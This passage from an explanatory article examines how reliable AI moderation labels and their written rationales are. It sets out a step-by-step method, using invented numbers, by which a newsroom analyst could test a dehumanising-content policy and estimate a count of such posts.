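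A separate test checked the labels using 457 pairs of captioned images. Both versions in a pair had the same image, but one caption made it harmful and the other made it harmless. The best result was correct labels on both versions for only about 35 per cent of the pairs. This test is more useful to a newsroom than a grade out of 10 because it shows whether the label depends on what makes the content harmful.

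People can rate explanations much more harshly than GPT-5.4-mini did. In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) asked 15 AI researchers how useful and trustworthy they expected explanations of abusive-language labels to be. The participants then rated explanations that four small models, including Llama 2, gave for English posts. When they answered the general questions again, their ratings fell by 48 per cent for usefulness and 64 per cent for trustworthiness.

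Those percentages are hard to interpret. If the average trust rating had started at 3.5 out of 5, a fall of 64 per cent would leave it at about 1.3, which would require nearly everyone to choose the lowest rating. The paper reports only that more than 30 per cent did. The models are also very old, and the participants rated their own expertise in abusive language at 2.47 out of 5 on average. The ratings show disappointment with those explanations and can't be compared directly with the grades from GPT-5.4-mini.

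Participants also rejected 39 per cent of the human reference explanations, so agreement with a reference doesn't guarantee a good explanation. BERTScore tended to rate the models' explanations higher than the participants did, which is a reason not to read too much into a score such as 0.86. Eleven of the 15 wanted explanations that fit human reasoning, and three wanted ones that fit the model's. Some of the interviewed fact-checkers had a similar preference.

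### Testing a policy in a newsroom

OpenAI names four early testers of gpt-oss-safeguard: SafetyKit, Tomoro, Discord and ROOST, a group that develops open safety tools. None is a newsroom or a fact-checking organisation. ROOST's chief technology officer praised how the model explained its reasoning, but OpenAI published no figures from that testing. A newsroom would therefore have to test the explanations on its own material.

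Suppose a media-monitoring analyst wants to count dehumanising posts during a local election. The first draft of the policy reads: "Label a post dehumanising if it compares people to animals, vermin, diseases or objects because of their race, religion, disability or migration status. Do not label a post that quotes such a comparison to reject it." The analyst could test it like this, with invented numbers:

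1. **Label a sample by hand.** The analyst takes 200 random posts and 200 from a search for words such as "rats" and "plague". If harmful posts were as rare as on Bluesky, the random half would contain only about five. Two people label all 400 before they see the model's output, and then set half of them aside.
2. **Read the reasoning where the labels differ.** Some mistakes show that the policy is unclear. In others the model has misread the post or cited a rule that isn't in the policy, and rewording the policy may not help.
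3. **Edit the policy and predict the changes.** The hand-labellers had wanted to include the post about pensioners and snails, so the analyst adds "age". Before running the model again, the analyst lists 12 posts whose labels should change. Ten of them do, but so do four posts that have nothing to do with age. The analyst needs to find out why before using the new version.
4. **Edit the posts.** The analyst picks 50 posts that the model labelled dehumanising because of a comparison with animals, and rewrites them without it. "Pensioners are snails behind the wheel" becomes "Pensioners are slow behind the wheel". The label changes for 35 of the 50. After an edit that shouldn't matter, such as "village" for "town", it changes for two.
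5. **Run the final policy on the posts set aside.** The analyst does this only once, because further edits would fit the policy to those posts too.

In the fourth step, the comparison seems to have determined the label for about two thirds of the posts. The other 15 labels stayed the same without the comparison, even though the rationale gave it as the reason. Some of those posts may contain a second insult. In others, the model may be reacting to the mention of a group, which the analyst could check with harmless posts such as "Pensioners enjoyed the spring market".

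The analyst can also delete a rule that no rationale cites and rerun the model. If the labels change more than they do between two identical runs, the rule was affecting them without appearing in the explanations. This seems worth trying, given how many rules Gemma 4 never cited.

A label that changes as predicted shows that the comparison affects the model's output, but not that the rationale describes how the model reached the label. For a count of dehumanising posts, the comparison's effect on the label is more important. The total depends on hand labels. Suppose the model flags 800 of 10,000 posts, and hand-labelled random samples of flagged and unflagged posts suggest that 75 per cent of its flags are right and that it finds 80 per cent of the dehumanising posts. The best estimate is 800 × 0.75 / 0.80, or 750 posts. The analyst could publish that figure with a margin of error and the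 text of the policy, without asking readers to trust the model's explanations.
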